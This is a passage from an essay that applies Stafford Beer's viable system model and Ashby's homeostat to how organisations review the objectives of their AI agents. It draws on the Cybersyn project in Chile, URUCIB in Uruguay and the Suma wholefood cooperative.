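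Beer expressed this division of labour in two axioms. The variety of System 3 must equal that of System 4, and the variety of System 5, the policy function, must equal whatever variety is left over after Systems 3 and 4 have dealt with each other. A manager could hardly measure these quantities, so in practice the axioms amount to advice that Systems 3 and 4 should be equally well equipped and that System 5 should handle only what they leave unsettled.

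When one side dominates, the argument stops. Beer quotes a journal's warning that without constant exchange System 3 is prone to a "narrow tunnel" syndrome and System 4 to "flights of imagination". If the support managers had all the influence, the company would go on improving its closure rate, whereas under the intelligence staff it might start a new service every quarter and finish none of them. The policy function has to strengthen the weaker side, for example by paying for the test that the support managers don't want. Beer also recommended a room where all three functions could meet. *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (Espejo, 2022) describes one in Chile whose designers wanted to balance short-term achievements with long-term trends.

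Beer proposed measures for both sides to debate. Brocklesby and colleagues list three quantities. Actuality is what the organisation achieves now, capability is what it could achieve with its present resources, and potentiality is what it could achieve by developing its resources and removing constraints. Actuality divided by capability is productivity, capability divided by potentiality is latency, and the product of the two ratios is performance.

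Suppose the dental practice treats 80 patients a day, could treat 90 with its present staff and rooms, and could treat 120 if it expanded. Its productivity is 80 ÷ 90, or 0.89, its latency is 90 ÷ 120, or 0.75, and its performance is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67. Better day-to-day management can't raise performance above 0.75, which gives the intelligence function a reason to demand attention. But these ratios are all calculated from numbers of patients treated, so they can't show whether the practice ought to aim for healthier teeth instead.

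People in operations can also start the argument. Brocklesby and colleagues say that a unit should be able to question its guidelines when local conditions change. Managers should accept a suggested change if it stays within the organisation's policies and doesn't conflict with other units' work. This is double-loop learning about rules, but it doesn't extend to policy. A receptionist could get the hours for reminder texts changed this way, but not the decision to keep every chair full.

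The whole loop has to run fast enough to keep up with events. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer suspected that organisations were taking longer to implement changes than the average interval between new technologies, and thought this was bound to cause trouble. If a company needs a year to revise an agent's objective but replaces the model behind the agent every four months, each revision will rest on evidence about a model the company no longer uses.

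### How System 5 fixes an organisation's identity

Internal control and intelligence can refer their disagreements to the policy function, but the policy function has nobody above it inside the organisation. Beer called this logical closure. He regarded the number of functions as arbitrary, but not the closure, because "only this determines an identity". An organisation without closure could describe all its activities but would have no way to settle its identity.

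System 5 is much harder to find in a real organisation than to draw in a diagram. Beer imagined a manager asking "What business are we in?" and observed that the answer depends on who "we" are. Shareholders, employees, customers and tax officials would all answer differently. He encountered the worst confusion of his career over the purpose of a health system, for which he found as many answers as there were interests involved. In Chile, Beer had taken President Salvador Allende to be System 5, but Allende told him that it was the people.

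Beer's account therefore makes the policy function responsible for choosing a purpose but doesn't establish who belongs to that function. For the dental practice, the partners are the obvious candidates because they own the business, but the patients might disagree, as might the health service if it pays for the treatment. An owner who wants to review an agent's objective has to settle who belongs to the policy function before the loop can produce a decision.

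The need to keep an identity also limits how far the purpose can change. Beer repeatedly met organisations that had to adapt so much that he wondered whether they or anyone else would recognise them afterwards. He compared this to the philosophical puzzle of whether an apple is still the same apple after someone takes a large bite out of it. The policy function has to let the purpose change while keeping the organisation recognisable, and these duties can conflict. If the reminder team would do best to disband, its own policy function is badly placed to decide that. Beer's model describes how organisations survive, which doesn't show whether they are worth keeping.

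### The purpose of a system is what it does

In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), Beer wrote that the purpose of a system is what it does. He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do.

One of Beer's examples was a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops instead of keeping plenty in each. His own car kept developing new faults before his garage could get the parts for the old ones. He supposed the company saw this as a system for tying up less money in stock, but he saw it as a system for not supplying spare parts.

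Owners can use the maxim to test an agent's stated objective by comparing it with a list of what the agent regularly brings about, including side effects. The support agent's stated objective is to solve customers' problems at lower cost. Each month it closes 80,000 tickets and saves staff time, but it also drives customers away, and the company ends up worse off. If that goes on for a year, nobody can reasonably say that the agent serves its stated objective.

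The test is more useful for rejecting a claimed purpose than for finding the right one, because every system has many effects. The support agent also uses electricity and fills a database, but nobody would call either of those its purpose. Someone has to choose which effects matter, and that choice depends on the observer. Beer accepted that observers attribute purposes to systems, which is why he and the car company could describe the same stockroom so differently.

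An agent can also pass the test with a worthless objective. Suppose the dental practice's reminder agent does reduce missed appointments, as it is meant to. Its effects then match its stated purpose, but the practice has a standby list and no longer needs that result. Comparing the stated purpose with the effects won't show this. The maxim helps find objectives that an agent fails to serve, so it is most useful for the gap between metric and objective that Goodhart's law describes. It is much less useful for finding objectives that have become outdated.

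### A machine that changed its own rules

Beer designed his model from the start as a set of interlocking homeostats, based on a machine that Ashby had built. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) describes the homeostat as four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Every unit sends a current to the other three, so when one magnet moves, the rest move too. After a push, the magnets return to the centre under some settings and swing away faster and faster under others.

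The machine has two loops. In the inner loop, the currents push the magnets back towards the centre if the settings are suitable. The outer loop acts only when a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre. A relay then closes, and a switch moves to a new setting, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch keeps moving to new settings until the magnet stays within the limit. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, which gives 390,625 combinations.

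Ashby tested a single unit by reversing one of its connections, so the current that had corrected the magnet now pushed it further out. The first new setting happened to work, and the magnet came back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

He called a system of this kind ultrastable, and used the example of an autopilot to explain the difference. A normal autopilot corrects an aircraft's roll through the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the autopilot makes every roll worse until the aircraft crashes. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll passed the limit, the homeostat would try new settings until one levelled the aircraft.

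In Ashby's later terms, the outer loop protects the essential variables, the quantities that must stay within certain limits for an organism to live. In a lecture, Di Paolo (2006) explains that Ashby thought organisms faced frequent small disturbances and occasional lasting changes in their conditions. The inner loop deals with the small disturbances, and the outer loop deals with the lasting changes. In an organisation, internal control acts as the inner loop when it brings an agent back to its target, and the intelligence and policy functions act as the outer loop when they change the target.

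Ultrastability appeals to anyone with more agents than they can supervise. Ashby calculated that stabilising an ordinary system of a thousand variables means setting at least a thousand parameters correctly. An ultrastable system of the same size needs about six specifications, because the designer decides only which limits matter and the machine searches for settings that respect them.

The homeostat is a poor guide to how an organisation should look for a new purpose, though, because it has no way to separate promising settings from hopeless ones without trying them. If one setting in ten is stable, it needs ten attempts on average. A machine can make those in a few moments, but a company that tried one new objective each quarter would need two and a half years.

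The outer loop also responds only after damage has crossed a limit. The company with the support agent normally loses 20,000 customers a month, and the agent raises that to 21,000. If the directors had set an alarm at 25,000, it would not have sounded. Beer's intelligence function is meant to improve on this by having staff look ahead and compare possible changes before anything crosses a limit. Their judgement replaces a random search, and the homeostat provides no evidence about how good that judgement will be.

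### Who sets the limits?

The homeostat changes its settings but never its limit. Ashby built the relay to close at about 45 degrees, and the machine cannot discover that 30 would be better. Biology fixes the equivalent limits in an animal, since a body that gets too hot or too cold will die. In a company, people choose which quantities count as essential and how far each can move. They could choose profit, customer departures or patients' health, and the same mechanism would keep any of them within its limits.

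Ashby made the separation explicit by adding a controller, C, to the game between a disturbance, D, and a regulator, R. C chooses the target and R acts to achieve it. If R regulates perfectly, C has complete control over the outcome whatever D does, so R will achieve a foolish target as reliably as a wise one.

Someone could add a third loop to change the limits, but it would need its own standard for deciding when the limits were wrong, and a fourth loop would have the same problem. The dental practice might change the reminder agent's target because it wants fewer empty chairs. It might then question that aim because it wants more profit, and question the aim of profit because the partners want to care for their patients. At every stage the practice has to take some standard as given to judge another.

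Beer had two ways to stop this regress. One is closure, which ends it inside the organisation by making the policy function answerable to itself. The other is recursion, which passes the question to a larger system that the organisation belongs to and that can judge it. For example, the front desk gets its standard from the partners, and the partners may get theirs from a chain of clinics. Both are sensible arrangements because they establish who makes the final decision at each level, but neither shows that the decision is right, since a chain of clinics can also have a mistaken purpose.

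### How the functions fail

Beer described the breakdowns of viable systems as pathologies. The most relevant here is the collapse of System 5 (policy) into System 3 (internal control), which begins when nobody does the work of System 4 (intelligence). According to the journal he quotes, business people easily see the need for operations, internal control and policy, but often fail to see why they need coordination and intelligence. Without an intelligence function, the policy function receives information only about present operations.

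Career paths make this worse, because most directors in System 5 were promoted from System 3, where they were good at solving operational problems. They now feel like "demi-gods with no clear duties beyond being wise and pleasant". When something goes wrong in operations, they go back to their old jobs to deal with a problem they understand, and Beer thought that they seldom returned. He compared an organisation in this state to a cat without its higher brain, which kicks when someone prods it but can't plan or judge.

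A company that runs agents could easily follow this path. Suppose the person who built its first successful agents becomes head of AI, responsible for deciding what all the agents are for. One of them starts sending customers the wrong invoices. The new head knows the code and spends three weeks repairing it, and everyone is grateful. The review of objectives doesn't take place, but nobody complains, because none of the objectives the head would have questioned was causing an alarm.

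The same thing can happen one level down. Brocklesby and colleagues describe System 3 collapsing into System 1 when managers promoted from operations try to run operations from above. Beer attributes this kind of collapse to habit. Brocklesby and colleagues add that senior managers' own results often depend on how the operational units perform, so they want to control those units closely. The managers become overloaded, neglect their own work and lose touch with local conditions, and customers may get a worse service. The managers can also come to believe that System 3 runs the organisation, since it helps both to manage the present and to plan the future.

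Incentives add to the pressure. Beer complained that management penalises innovation heavily, and told a story about a medal showing Prometheus that he received in Sweden in 1958. Beer took the figure as a symbol of science, because Prometheus brought fire from heaven. The man in charge of the event replied that the medal was for innovators, and that it showed Prometheus because he ended up chained to a rock with his liver pecked out. A manager who proposes dropping a colleague's successful agent may also be penalised.

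It is unclear how common the collapse is. Beer based his remarks on his experience as a consultant, and admitted in 1989 that nobody had kept a systematic archive of the model's applications. He said his confidence came largely from how quickly the model produced a diagnosis, since an experienced user could identify about half a dozen causes of concern within a day or so. But a quick diagnosis can be wrong, and a consultant who expects System 4 to be missing may conclude that it is missing in any organisation. The explanation from promotion is plausible because it assumes only ordinary motives. It concerns people with careers, so it applies to the managers of AI agents and not to the agents.

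Beer also rejected the idea that an existing organisation must be viable. Its days might be numbered, like those of a maker of buggy whips, or it might survive at enormous cost. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory of pathologies hard to test, because a supporter can say that any organisation doing well without an intelligence function hasn't failed yet.

A different pathology could affect the reviewers. In a seminar transcript, *Stafford Beer On Managerial Cybernetics*, Beer complains about support staff who behave as if they were operations and work to preserve themselves. His example was the civil service, whose job is to help ministers. He accused civil servants of looking after their own future and their pensions. A team that reviews agents' objectives is support staff in this sense. If its budget grows with the number of reviews it completes, it has a reason to keep pointless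 agents running so that it can review them again.

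## What did the projects in Chile and Uruguay build, and what did they leave out?

Beer tried to apply his model to several national governments, including those of Chile and Uruguay. In Chile, from 1971 to 1973, he and a local team built a communications network and software to monitor factories, and started on tools for the intelligence function. In Uruguay, from 1985 to 1988, a local team that Beer advised built a faster reporting system, which outlasted the president who ordered it. Both governments learned more about what was happening in their economies, but neither project gave them a working way to reconsider their objectives.

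### A plan with all five functions

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970 and set out to make the country socialist by constitutional means. By the end of 1971 the government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the most important industries, according to the historian Eden Medina in *Project Cybersyn*. CORFO, the state development corporation, had to manage the growing public sector. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who held its third-highest post, knew Beer's work and wrote to ask for advice. Beer arrived in November 1971 and made eleven trips in all.

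The team called the project Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". In *The State Machine*, Medina (2005) maps it onto Beer's model at the level of CORFO. The committees for industries such as textiles and steel were operations. Two of the project's four parts, the telex network and the monitoring software, belonged to coordination. The other two, the economic simulator and the operations room, belonged to the intelligence function. CORFO's general managers were internal control, and its executive vice-president was the policy function.

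Beer also wanted an intelligence function inside each state enterprise, but very few enterprises had anyone doing that work. Chile is a useful test of his model because the design included all five functions, and the designers had to create the intelligence function almost from scratch.

| Part | Function in the plan | State by September 1973 | Known decisions based on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Coordination | In daily use | Directing trucks and supplies during a strike |
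| Monitoring software | Coordination | Running for some industries, with long delays | None |
| Economic simulator | Intelligence | Experimental | None |
| Operations room | Intelligence | Prototype | None |

### The telex network

Telex machines sent typed messages to each other over telephone lines and radio links. The team found 400 of these machines in storage, where they had sat since the previous government bought them. Each enterprise was to send its figures to CORFO once a day. Staff there copied the figures onto punch cards and fed the cards into the one mainframe computer the project could use.

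The network was running by March 1972. Roberto Cañete, who led the work, sometimes won over factory managers by promising them a free telex machine, and even private firms asked to join. A factory's connection was therefore weak evidence that its manager cared about cybernetics.

In October 1972, 40,000 truck owners went on strike against the government and blocked roads, and shopkeepers and professional associations joined them. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012) describes how Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace for the president, the cabinet, party leaders and trade unionists. Telex machines linked it to other centres for areas such as transport, energy and food supply. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials used it to find out which roads were open, send fuel where it was most needed and direct about 200 trucks whose drivers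 were still loyal.

Members of the project and outsiders who used the network agreed that it helped the government survive until the strike ended on 2 November. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2022) is more sceptical. In notes also titled *Project Cybersyn*, he points out that the strike ended in a political compromise that brought generals into the cabinet. He accepts that the network bought the government time and a stronger bargaining position, but says that telegrams would have worked too, and that nobody used the monitoring software or any cybernetic principle.

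During the strike, the government had a policy function in close contact with operations, which Flores had improvised. Its task was to keep food and fuel moving, and deciding that this was worthwhile did not require a network. Afterwards, CORFO staff used the telex messages to write a daily report on production, transport and points of crisis, which a messenger took to the palace. Economic statistics had previously taken six months to collect. The daily report was the project's clearest lasting success, and it served internal control.

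### The software that looked for trouble

The monitoring software, Cyberstride, was meant to warn managers of problems before they became serious. Engineers visited each plant and chose about five to seven measures, such as energy use, raw material supplies and worker attendance. The government controlled 420 firms by the end, so seven measures for each would have come to 2,940 numbers, compared with about 50 million in a scheme Soviet planners had considered.

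Cyberstride used Bayesian forecasting, which revises the probability of each explanation as new figures arrive. It tried to work out whether an unusual figure was a one-off, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. In a simplified example, attendance at a mill falls sharply, and past records suggest a 10 per cent chance that such a fall will last. If it is a lasting fall, each later day has a 95 per cent chance of being low too. If it was a one-off, that chance is 5 per cent. After a second low day, the probability of a lasting problem is

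(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.68.

After a third low day, the probability is 0.98. The software would calculate that probability two days after the first drop if it received daily figures, but two weeks after if it received weekly ones.

The software produced its first results on 21 March 1972, and by May 1973 the system covered about a quarter of the nationalised industries. But the figures arrived late. The project moved from the country's most powerful mainframe to a less busy one because results were taking more than 48 hours. Medina reports that getting managers to send their figures every day was even more frustrating. Juan Francisco Sánchez, who worked for CORFO's textile committee, recalled that "our urgencies were brutal" and that he had no patience for requests to send in papers.

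Accounts of the total delay differ. Espejo, the project's operations director, recalls a few days, which the team called "almost real time". Ganón, the engineer who later led the Uruguayan project, writes in *Stafford Beer y URUCIB* that the full cycle could take more than two weeks. He includes the time CORFO spent analysing a warning and contacting the factory, which may explain the difference. If deliveries stopped when a mill had ten days' supply of cotton, the mill would shut down before a warning that took two weeks arrived. Shalizi concludes that Cyberstride failed completely at early warning, and mentions no specific decision that it prompted.

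Cyberstride was also meant to protect the factories' independence. When it found a problem, it was supposed to alert only the factory's manager, who had a set time to solve it. If the problem continued, the alert would go to the committee for that industry, then to CORFO's managers. Beer called setting these time limits "designing freedom", because no one above a factory would intervene if it solved its own problems in time.

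In practice, factories did not get time to fix problems first. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent the results to CORFO without notifying the factory managers. According to her later book, which Shalizi quotes, staff alerted the enterprise, CORFO's telex room and Espejo "all at the same time". The two accounts disagree about whether the factory received the warning, but in both the centre knew about the problem before the factory could fix it. A company makes the same choice if its head office can see every agent's errors as they happen, even if its policy is to let local teams handle those errors.

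### The simulator and the operations room

The economic simulator, CHECO, was meant to let the government test long-term policies before adopting them. The systems engineer Ron Anderton did most of the work in England, and a Chilean team checked his calculations. The first tests used national statistics and gave poor results, which the team blamed on the age of the data. By September 1972 they had a rough model of the whole economy, but Beer admitted that "no-one was anxious to place reliance on the results". The strike then drew attention away from the simulator, although work on it continued in 1973.

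Shalizi found no sign in Medina's book that any decision-maker had consulted the simulator. He also thought it would have been extremely hard to connect its models to the figures coming in by telex. Even a good simulator could only have estimated how a policy would affect output and prices, and someone would still have had to answer the largest question, which was how much each of them mattered.

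The operations room was meant to bring those decisions together in one place. It was hexagonal, with seven fibreglass chairs facing each other and buttons on the armrests that changed what appeared on the walls. One wall showed urgent problems with flashing red lights, another had a large diagram of Beer's model, and a third had a board with magnets for trying out changes to the economy. Beer banned writing in the room because he thought paper got in the way of conversation.

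The screens displayed slides from projectors hidden behind the wall and were not connected to a computer. Graphic designers had drawn every chart by hand, so people in the room could look only at charts that someone had already thought to draw. This seriously limited the room's use for an intelligence function, whose staff are supposed to notice what nobody expected. Espejo accepts another criticism, that the room had few means of sending decisions to the people who had to carry them out. He thinks this reflected the haste of the project's last months and did not discredit the idea.

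Allende visited the prototype room on 30 December 1972, sat in one of the chairs and pressed a button. Several team members remembered that this short-circuited the electrical system. On 8 September 1973 he asked for the room to be moved to the palace, but Shalizi suggests he mainly wanted to be closer to the centre of the telex network.

The project also gathered very little information from outside the factories, a problem that a faster computer would not have solved. Ganón notes that Cybersyn had no financial data and nothing on copper or agriculture, because other ministries dealt with those. Prices rose by 183 per cent in the year to March 1973. After the strike, Flores concluded that even a finished Cybersyn could do nothing about inflation, the lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices or the black market. These were the changes an intelligence function most needed to study. The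 project instead measured production, and raising it was central to the government's plans.

### "At last, the people"

Beer met Allende on 12 November 1971, with Cañete whispering translations to each of them. Allende had trained as a pathologist and quickly understood a model based on the nervous system. Beer explained its functions one by one. When he reached System 5, the policy function, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, the people". Beer published this account ten years later and repeated it to Medina in 2001. Cañete confirmed it in 2003.

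The remark has at least two possible meanings. Allende may have meant that ordinary Chileans should decide what the economy was for. But Medina notes that he often equated his own leadership with the rule of the people, so he may instead have meant that the president would decide in their name. The project's diagrams didn't resolve this ambiguity. One put CORFO's executive vice-president in System 5, another put the state-appointed manager of each enterprise there, and a third showed a worker in both System 1 and System 5.

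If the people were the policy function, they needed a way to take part. Allende had asked for a system that was "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic", and Beer wanted workers to help model their own factories. Medina examined whether this happened at the Yarur textile mill, where it should have been easiest. The mill had about 3,000 workers, a telex machine, its own computer and some of the government's best managers. The workers already sat on management committees and had once rejected the annual financial report because they couldn't understand it.

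Medina found that workers at the Yarur mill did not know Cybersyn existed. Tomás Kohn, the engineer who modelled the mill, told her that his approach was "fairly technocratic" and didn't involve talking to the people who ran the machines. A manager said he had sent in the mill's figures himself, with at most an assistant to help. Medina also advertised for workers from any factory who remembered the project, and found none. The one partial exception was an electrical appliance maker, whose manager recalled using the measures to reward workers for collective output. He also directed the state computer agency, and the factory dropped the work when he left.

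Beer proposed a more direct link between the public and the government. Meters in people's homes would let them signal pleasure or displeasure while they watched a political speech on television, and the total would go to the government or the studio. This would have been an alarm channel for a whole country, but the team built only a handful of prototypes. People could have used the meters to show that they disliked a policy, but not to propose another one.

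### What the coup cut short

The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973 and stopped the project. The simulator was then less than two years old, and more time might have improved it. The coup also ended plans to train workers and to build simple chalk-and-blackboard versions of the operations room in factories.

Other parts of the plan had failed before the coup. CORFO was receiving warnings without giving factories time to respond, and engineers had modelled Yarur without involving its workers. In April 1973 Kohn wrote to Beer that managers did not accept or even understand the "revolution in management". They welcomed the tools as a way to do traditional management more effectively. That month, Beer warned that adopting only parts of the project could produce "an old system of government with some new tools".

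These failures don't prove that the plan was unworkable. Factory managers were dealing with strikes and shortages, and the United States was cutting off credit and funding the opposition. A calmer country might have had more time for workers' committees and long-term models, and Beer got a chance to test this in Uruguay.

### A president's favourite indicators

Uruguay returned to civilian rule in 1985 after twelve years of dictatorship. The new president, Julio María Sanguinetti, asked the engineer Víctor Ganón to find a way to use computers in the presidency, which had none. Ganón had wanted to do a project like Chile's since reading one of Beer's lectures in London ten years earlier. He wrote to Beer, who replied that he had been waiting twelve years for such a letter. They named the project URUCIB, short for *Uruguay* and *cibernética*.

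On 3 July 1986 they asked President Sanguinetti what information he wanted. Ganón recalls that Sanguinetti sent for a folder he received each month from the central bank, skimmed the monetary figures and stopped at a page near the end. "These are my favourite indicators," he told them. The page listed items such as litres of milk delivered to the national dairy cooperative, cattle slaughtered, bus tickets sold in Montevideo, building permits and cement used. Sanguinetti said he was a politician and wanted to know how people felt.

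These figures came closer to testing the government's objectives than anything Cybersyn had collected. A factory can raise its output while people get poorer, but poorer people may buy fewer bus tickets. A fall in bus ticket sales could also mean that more people had bought cars, so someone had to find out the cause and then decide whether the government should change course. The support agent's owners needed a similar figure for what happened to customers after a support request was closed.

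Beer and the Uruguayans disagreed about where the indicators should come from. Beer wanted all of them to come from models of organisations and flow charts of production, as in Chile. Ganón's team accepted those but also wanted the president's list and figures from the economy ministry and the central bank. Looking back, Ganón thought Beer's rule ignored the outside world, including the market and the factories' customers. Beer's own model includes an intelligence function for monitoring the outside world, but Ganón's criticism fits what happened in Chile. Beer was worried that people would see the project as technocratic, so he urged the team to include democratic and social measures from the start.

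In late 1987 Beer asked to be described as a consultant, because the title of co-director wrongly suggested that he had some control. He predicted that the project would take many years, but the team had it ready by August 1988 and delivered it to Sanguinetti that October. The data now moved electronically, and a dedicated personal computer processed them. The system automatically sent warnings to the president's management centre. Sanguinetti could learn what had happened the day before, without the delay that had severely limited Cyberstride.

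The opposition candidate, Luis Alberto Lacalle, won the next election and, according to Ganón, used URUCIB throughout his term. The province of Buenos Aires and the presidents of Nicaragua and Argentina adopted it too, and Nicaragua was still using it in 2005. URUCIB was a success by ordinary standards for a government computer system. Its use by rival politicians in several countries also shows that it did not depend on any particular set of objectives.

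### Did URUCIB use the model?

Espejo thinks URUCIB left out the most important part. After reading *No hay gato*, Ganón's book about the project, he wrote to Ganón in December 2019 and praised the software, the management centre and their influence on national decisions. But he found no results from the viable system model, and nothing about how it might change the balance of power between the government and companies. He saw URUCIB as an executive information system, software that shows senior managers their key figures, and wrote that it might have made society more efficient but not more effective.

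Ganón disagrees. One of his teams drew viable system models and flow charts of Uruguayan industries, and he lists this work as one of the project's four components. *URUguay CIBernético*, Metaphorum's introduction to his account of the project, is subtitled "Successfully implementing Stafford Beer's ideas". Ganón had also told Espejo that emphasizing the balancing of variety could have made the model ideological. Espejo replied that managers always control variety somehow, often by coercion, so leaving the subject out was no more neutral than including it.

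The two accounts can be reconciled, because the team set out to apply Beer's theory and built the part of it that their president could use every morning. They did model organisations, but Ganón's account in *URUCIB* (2022) doesn't mention any government body that gained or lost authority as a result. His list of components has no economic simulator either, so the project had even fewer tools for studying the future than Cybersyn. Ganón also says the team did not know at the time that they were making an executive information system.

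### Three accounts of Chile

The three main accounts of Cybersyn agree on most of the facts but judge the project by different criteria. Medina judges it by its political aims, and concludes that it failed to increase workers' participation and gave factory managers, officials and technical experts more power. She also argues that its designers had a narrow idea of who would use that power. They gave the chairs in the operations room large buttons so that men who couldn't type would not need a female typist there.

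Shalizi thinks that if Chile's government had survived and finished the project, it would have had an early version of a dashboard, a display of performance figures with alerts. A dashboard can be useful if it measures the right things and people can act on them. But it would not have been a planning system or a replacement for markets, and who gained from it would have depended on who saw the figures and made the decisions. He adds that Medina doesn't discuss whether factories might have sent false figures, which would have mattered if the system had become important.

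Espejo thinks such criticisms miss the point, because the project's great contribution was the viable system model and not its technology. As evidence, he says clients of the firm he later founded wanted help with their organisation more than they wanted software. The model did become popular later, but that doesn't show that anyone in Chile used it to reorganise the government. Espejo's own priorities were also different then. In May 1973 he wrote to Beer that ideological problems came second in the short term, and that models of practical economic problems could help to dismantle the bureaucracy. Medina reports that Beer was increasingly frustrated by what he saw as Espejo's technocratic leanings.

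Shalizi and Medina have the better evidence on whether the intelligence and policy functions worked. Espejo defends the value of the design, and he accepts several of the faults in what the team built.

### Do organisations build reporting and leave out review?

Both projects fit the idea that organisations find it easier to build reporting systems than to review their objectives. In Chile the designers planned and spent money on tools for the intelligence function, but the government relied on the telex network. In Uruguay the president had modern equipment, political stability and a loyal team, so neither slow computers nor a coup can explain why the project stopped at reporting.

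However, two cases with the same adviser and nearly the same design are weak support for a general rule. Reporting may come first because other work depends on it, and Cybersyn, which lasted less than two years, may not have had time for the rest. That explanation works less well for Uruguay, where two presidents used the finished system over several years.

A better objection is that a government may not need a special system to question its objectives, because its opponents will do that anyway. Both countries already had ways to review the government's purpose. Chileans voted in congressional elections in March 1973, Uruguayans replaced the governing party in 1989, and cabinets and newspapers argued about policy throughout. In Chile, the project's leaders also reconsidered its purpose after the strike. Flores came to doubt that technology could save the government, while Beer wanted to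 extend cybernetics to distribution, consumption and the whole process of government. They reached these opposite conclusions without using the simulator or the operations room.

A company's AI agents usually have no equivalent of an opposition party. Customers can leave and employees can complain, but nobody regularly votes on whether the support agent should exist. The objection is therefore weaker for agents than for governments, and the company would have to organize that debate itself.

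The technical problems apply least to AI agents. A company can collect its agents' records in seconds and give each team its own software for spotting unusual results, as Shalizi says factory managers can today. The human problems still apply much more, because they concern the people in charge. Kohn's managers wanted tools for the work they already did, and the engineers at Yarur found it easier to talk to management than to the workers. Someone who reviews an agent by reading its dashboard and interviewing its owner, but never speaks to a customer, could make the same mistake.

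## What happened when companies, cooperatives and public bodies used the model?

Organisations that used the viable system model changed who made decisions and how people shared information, but in the best-documented cases nobody dropped an objective as a result. The fullest record comes from Suma, a British wholefood cooperative. Its members rebuilt their policy function (System 5) but never got an intelligence function (System 4) working, and the business grew anyway. In Colombia, a project to reform government auditing trained many auditors but produced no clear measure of its effects. The chip maker Intel, which wasn't using the model, did leave its original business, but a rule for sharing out factory capacity had already moved most of its production to other products.

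The people who wrote these accounts of the model in use had often worked for the organisation or advised it.

### Five people without a planning department

In *The VSM Guide*, Walker (2020) describes two cooperatives he belonged to. He helped set up the smaller one, Hebden Water Milling, in 1980. Its five members blended and packaged wholefoods, made every decision by consensus and usually finished their weekly meeting in ten minutes. They had no formal structure, but profits were good.

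Walker used this cooperative to test the model. If the model had implied that such a group couldn't be viable, he would have seriously doubted its usefulness to cooperatives. He found all the model's functions, but the same five people performed all of them. When they packed rice, they were doing the work of operations. When a machine broke down or a customer suddenly wanted a lot of muesli, they stopped, discussed who could stay late and went back to work. They planned further ahead in much the same way.

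The case supports the idea that Beer's functions are kinds of work and don't need separate staff. But it was an easy test of the model, because Walker already knew that the cooperative was doing well, and if any conversation about next month counts as an intelligence function, almost every group of colleagues has one.

Walker also thought that this kind of viability was fragile, because it depended on everyone being present, well informed and willing to speak. A new member might leave planning to the founders, and people whose daily work takes a lot of concentration, such as programmers in a cooperative, might have little energy left to think about anything else. He recommended giving future plans a regular place on the agenda. The same advice would suit a small team that builds and owns AI agents.

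### How Suma outgrew its weekly meeting

Suma, the trading name of Triangle Wholefoods, began in the mid-1970s with a £4,000 loan. Five cooperative shops in the north of England agreed to buy everything they could from it. By 1986 Suma had about 35 workers and an annual turnover of around 6 million ecus, the European currency unit that came before the euro.

All 35 members were supposed to run the business together at a meeting every Wednesday afternoon, which was the only body with recognised power to make decisions. A two-hour meeting would give each person less than three and a half minutes to speak. Agendas grew, arguments became common, and members voted on the work of departments they knew little about. Some stopped attending, and others made decisions outside the rules because someone had to make them.

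Walker concluded that this meeting was Suma's policy function and was too large to work. He described the intelligence function as "almost completely absent". Temporary groups did what planning there was, and Suma had no five-year plan or formal market research. The departments also lacked the freedom to solve their own problems. Some other cooperatives had responded to growth by electing managers, but Suma's members objected to that on political grounds. Beer assured Walker that the model didn't require managers with authority over everyone else.

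In April 1987 Walker and three colleagues presented a set of reforms, which 25 of the 29 full members accepted. Suma then decided to run the old and new structures side by side for a time. The old committees refused to give up any of their powers, and several groups claimed the right to discuss the same issues. At one point the new central committee collapsed and handed its powers to the old finance and personnel committees. In November the reformers made seven further proposals. Members accepted the most important ones, including one to make the old committees purely advisory.

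| Proposal in 1987 | Function in Beer's model | Position in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Let departments run themselves within budgets | Operations | Almost complete |
| Create a committee of delegates to coordinate departments and improve overall performance | Coordination and internal control | Committee exists, but deals mainly with policy |
| Measure each department's performance daily | Internal control | Never formally adopted |
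| Create a group to study the outside world and propose strategies | Intelligence | Group exists, but has produced no proposals |
| Hold general meetings every three months for major policy | Policy | Rarely needed, because delegates handle most policy |

The new policy system worked well. Members met each week in groups of about ten, called sectors, which all discussed the same papers. Each sector sent a delegate to a central committee, the Hub, which adopted the majority view if there was one and otherwise sent the question back. A decision took effect only after a week, so anyone who had missed the discussion could ask to reopen it. Any five members could also call a general meeting. Members almost never used these safeguards, and in a later survey nobody listed the system among their complaints.

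Suma had found a way for everyone to belong to the policy function without meeting in the same room. This practically answers the question of who makes up System 5, which the designers of Chile's Cybersyn project never settled. However, it depends on the equal right of Suma's workers to decide what the business did. In most companies, the customers and staff affected by an AI agent have no such right unless the owners give it to them.

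The reformers had meant the Hub to deal with practical matters between departments, but its agenda filled with policy. As a result, no permanent body worked on helping departments perform better together.

### The planning group that proposed nothing

Suma's 1987 reforms clearly described an intelligence function. A new group would find out what was happening in the outside world, compare it with what Suma could do, research several options and recommend strategies to a general meeting. For months nothing happened, because members were busy with internal problems and gave the future a low priority.

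The marketing department revived the idea in 1988 because it needed a business plan to work within. Members elected three people to research possible strategies. The three considered a vast number of options but made no proposals.

By 1991 Suma had hired consultants to write a five-year business plan, and they recommended setting up a group to administer it. Walker expected the group to strengthen internal control, because it would analyse variances, the gaps between planned and actual results. A variance might show that Suma had sold fewer lentils than planned, but someone would still have to find out whether its customers were changing their diets. He concluded that Suma needed at least one person to look into such questions continuously, because an occasional planning meeting wasn't enough.

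The 1988 failure is the more useful one for anyone setting up reviews of AI agents. The three researchers had a mandate from their colleagues and plenty of ideas, but in Walker's account, nothing obliged them to choose one and put it to a vote. A team that studies hundreds of agents could likewise collect alternatives for years without choosing one.

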